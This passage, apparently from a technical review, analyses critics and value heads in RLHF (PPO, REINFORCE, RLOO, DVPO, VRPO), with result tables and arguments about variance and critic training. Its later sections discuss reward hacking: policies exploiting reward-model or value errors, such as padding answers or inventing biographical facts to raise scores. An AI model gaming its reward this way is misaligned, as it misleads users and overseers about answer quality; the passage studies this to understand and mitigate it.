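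They then compared complete methods on this dataset and on Reddit summaries, with Pythia-6.9B as a second model. "Vanilla policy gradient" is PPO at λ = 1 with the value head but without the probability ratio and its clipping. REINFORCE, an older algorithm, has no value head. It gives every token the response's total reward minus the average reward so far in training. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred a model's response to the one in the dataset, and the average length of the Llama responses in tokens.

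| Method | Value head | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Length, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE | no | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | no | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | no | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |

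The second and third rows are the most informative about the value head. At λ = 1 the value head serves only as a baseline, and here it did no better than a single running average for all prompts. The win rates in these rows differ by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the two methods are roughly tied. A useful value head should have done better than the running average, because only the value head can distinguish easy prompts from hard ones.

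RLOO's lead is harder to interpret. Its baseline is specific to each prompt, but it also trains on several responses per prompt at every step, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

PPO's Llama responses averaged 16.5 tokens, less than half the length under the vanilla policy gradient. Clipping is an unlikely cause, since it affected less than 5% of the loss and removing it made little difference. That leaves bootstrapping as a possible cause. When λ is below 1, a critic that underestimates the value of unfinished text biases the policy toward stopping early, as in the collapses on long reasoning tasks. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Ahmadian and colleagues report neither the critic's errors nor the λ used for PPO in this comparison.

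"Back to Basics" attributes the success of λ = 1 to RLHF having little variance to reduce, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens. In the paper's Llama model, after the first token, the most likely next token had about 60% of the probability on average, and the top 16 had more than 90%.

This concentration accounts for only a modest part of the reduction in noise. If the policy gives each token $a$ the probability $p_a$, the expected squared length of the log-probability gradient, taken with respect to the network's raw scores, is

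$$1 - \sum_a p_a^2.$$

For a policy that chooses at random from 32,000 tokens, this is almost 1. With an average top probability of 60%, it is at most 0.64. Response length matters far more, since a 5,000-token solution has over 80 times as many of these noisy terms as a 60-token answer. Batch size matters too, and the Llama runs used 2,048 responses per batch. The low variance therefore comes more from short responses and large batches than from human preferences, and it would not extend to a chat model that reasons for thousands of tokens before answering. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' later finding that critics help most on long tasks with small batches.

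### How to initialise the critic

The runs that collapsed on long reasoning tasks had started with a critic copied from a reward model. Zheng and colleagues tested this choice on dialogue in 2023, with a policy λ of 0.9, which makes the averaging window only ten tokens. They started the critic either from the reward model or from the supervised model (trained to imitate good answers) with a new value head. Early training differed slightly, but both runs converged to similar results. In a third run, they trained the critic alone before updating the policy. This made training more stable, and they recommended it as a general replacement for the usual gradual increase in learning rate.

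Value pretraining was therefore known to help in RLHF two years before VC-PPO, though in the dialogue runs it improved stability and was not needed to prevent a collapse. Several features of those runs could explain why a critic copied from a reward model did so little damage. The KL penalty kept the policy close to the supervised model, which limited how fast it could shorten its answers. The responses were probably also much shorter than a long chain of thought. The paper also defines the critic's target as the observed return, so the final score reached every position from the first update. VC-PPO later adopted the same combination of λ = 1 for the critic and a lower λ for the policy.

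Plain PPO did collapse in this work, but in the opposite direction. Responses became longer and more predictable, and the reward model scored them higher, but people and GPT-4 did not prefer them. The training losses converged smoothly throughout, so a falling value loss does not show that the policy is improving.

### Does training the critic online add information?

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* proposes Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), which trains a value model on scored responses from many language models and then freezes it, so all value learning happens before policy training. A critic that learns from a fixed reward model gets no new human judgements, so the paper calls training a reward model and then a critic "informationally equivalent" to training a value model directly.

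The correct value of a partial response changes with the policy, even when the reward model stays fixed. Suppose the policy completes a half-written answer well 30% of the time, scoring 1, and badly the rest of the time, scoring 0. The value of that half-written answer is 0.3. If training raises the success rate to 80%, the value becomes 0.8. The preference data contain no information about this change. An online critic learns it from the policy's new responses and their scores.

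The paper supports its claim with a lemma that the two routes lead to nearly the same policy gradient. The lemma assumes that both value estimates are within a small error of $Q^\pi$, the action value under the current policy. The conclusion follows immediately, since two estimates close to $Q^\pi$ are close to each other, but the hard part is getting estimates that accurate. The proof also computes the value from the reward model by averaging over the current policy's next tokens, and this average must be recomputed whenever the policy changes.

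The paper first replies that returns hardly depend on the policy, because an answer is good or bad whoever wrote it. This is true only of finished answers. Its second reply is that the value model also receives sample answers by the policy to other questions, from which it can infer the policy's abilities. This could help, since Shan and colleagues found that giving GPT-5 a description of the policy lowered its squared error as a critic from 0.164 to 0.129. But their own critic became accurate only after training on that policy's actual outcomes.

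DVPO also relies on its value model more heavily than PPO does, because it uses the predicted action value as the advantage. The final score of a response never enters the update, so it can't correct a wrong prediction.

An example in the paper raises doubts about these predictions. Asked "As an island, is Beijing located in Asia?", one response begins "Beijing is not an island" and another begins "Beijing is an island". The value model gives the word "is" −0.26 in the correct response and −0.62 in the wrong one, although the text up to that word is identical. The paper presents the lower number as a penalty for the mistake, but a value that depends only on the question and the text so far can't differ between the two responses. The gap must come from something else, such as different sample answers in the input.

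Even so, DVPO worked well in practice. The table shows results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult user requests.

| Starting model | Before RL | PPO | GRPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 10.4 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 10.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 12.6 | 19.4 | 21.8 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 20.6 | 36.3 | 34.1 | 39.2 |

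In the base-model runs, DVPO also used 23% to 34% less memory than PPO and took 32% to 44% less time per step. But these runs favoured a frozen critic, because they used only about 10,000 prompts and a target KL divergence of 0.1, compared with 6 in OpenAI's 2019 code. When a policy stays so close to its starting point, its values change little. The paper warns that a fixed critic may fail when the policy changes a lot, and suggests refreshing the critic periodically.

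The paper also reports that, with Llama 3 8B, its value model identifies the better of two responses 68.1% of the time, against 60.6% for PPO's critic. This comparison tests how well each model judges answers, many of them written by other language models, but the critic's task in PPO is to predict how well its own policy will do.

### Can the policy exploit errors in the value estimate?

A policy can exploit a reward model by producing text that the model scores too highly. Shan and colleagues argue that value estimates resist this, unlike process reward models, which reward the policy for intermediate steps. They write that a value estimate serves as a baseline, so it does not change the expected objective.

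That is correct at λ = 1, the setting they used, apart from the small bias that PPO's clipping can introduce. It becomes less accurate as λ falls, because bootstrapping then rewards the policy for reaching text whose value the critic overestimates.

Unlike a reward model's errors, an online critic's errors tend to shrink as it trains on the returns from text it overrated. If each batch removes a tenth of the remaining error, the bonus that text receives halves in about seven batches, and its total over the run is ten times its initial size. That can still be enough for the policy to learn an undesirable behavior. A frozen critic such as DVPO's is not corrected during training, so the policy can exploit its errors in the same way as a reward model's.

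The reward model's score helps to distinguish a policy that exploits the reward model from one that exploits value errors. Scores rise while answer quality falls when the policy exploits the reward model, but they stall or drop despite positive advantages when it exploits value errors. The lower training rewards that Ahmadian and colleagues saw at low λ fit exploitation of value errors.

A perfectly accurate critic gives no protection against a flawed reward model. Write the learned reward as the reward people would really give plus a flaw, $r_\phi = r^* + b$. Values are averages of rewards, so the advantage splits in the same way:

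$$A^\pi_\phi = A^\pi_{r^*} + A^\pi_b.$$

The second term rewards every token that makes the flaw more likely to raise the score. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the reward model gave a higher score to a longer biography of a gymnast, with an invented date and place of birth, than to a shorter one with the correct facts. An exact critic would predict a higher score once the policy began to add invented details, and PPO would learn to add them. With less noise in the advantages, the policy is quicker to learn real improvements and also quicker to learn to exploit the flaw.

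### Training on a noisy reward model

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) nevertheless claim in *VRPO* that a better value model reduces reward hacking. Their method passes the critic's hidden vector through an information bottleneck, a layer that adds random noise and penalises the critic for keeping more detail than it needs to predict the return. It also gives the critic a frozen token-prediction layer and an extra loss on the tokens where that layer's predictions are most uncertain. The frozen layer and extra loss are meant to keep the critic's features tied to the meaning of the text.

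In the main test with a learned reward, an assistant answers phone calls on a user's behalf. The policy and the reward model started from Qwen3-8B, and the reward model was trained on 36,000 labelled dialogues. GPT-4o scored the resulting conversations for how well they completed the task, handled details and read as dialogue. The table gives the average of the three scores in percent. The third column gives the results when Zhu and colleagues applied their method to the reward model instead of the critic.

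| Training step | GRPO | PPO | PPO, modified reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| 50 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 85.5 | 88.1 |
| 100 | 48.1 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 88.1 |
| 150 | 39.1 | 52.4 | 55.5 | 85.3 |
| 200 | 36.3 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 83.8 |
| Last | 36.2 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 83.8 |

At step 50, ordinary PPO was as good as VRPO ever became. Anyone who tested the model regularly and kept the best checkpoint would have gained nothing from the new critic. VRPO's benefit is that its quality then declined slowly, while PPO's collapsed, though VRPO still ended below the starting model.

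GRPO, which has no value head, collapsed first, so value errors can't be the root cause of the collapse. Zhu and colleagues trace it to the reward model's preference for long answers. Responses grew much longer under PPO and GRPO but stayed at about 95 tokens under VRPO.

At λ = 1, a more accurate critic could not prevent this, since the expected gradient would still follow the flawed reward. At lower λ, the critic could filter what the policy gets credit for. At λ = 0.95, for example, the first advantages in a 95-token response depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions. If the bottleneck stops the critic from representing the effect of length, the policy gets little credit for writing more. The same filter would also remove credit for any real quality that the critic fails to represent. Alternatively, VRPO may only slow the policy's learning, which would delay the exploitation without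 correcting it.

The paper doesn't report λ, so we can't use its results to distinguish between these explanations. Repeating the runs at λ = 1 would help, as would comparing answer quality at equal reward-model scores. The critic's explained variance rises in the paper's mathematics runs, but it is calculated against bootstrapped returns, which can make a poor critic look accurate.

Those mathematics runs used a different kind of noisy reward, based on the majority answer among five of the model's own attempts. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 22.4 over seven tests before training, 14.4 after GRPO, 20.6 after PPO and 25.1 after VRPO. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation and by response length, reached 23.7 without a value head, which weakens the evidence that value heads help. VRPO's lead over Dr. GRPO comes entirely from AIME 2024, where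 it solved 23.3% of the 30 problems and Dr. GRPO solved 13.3%.
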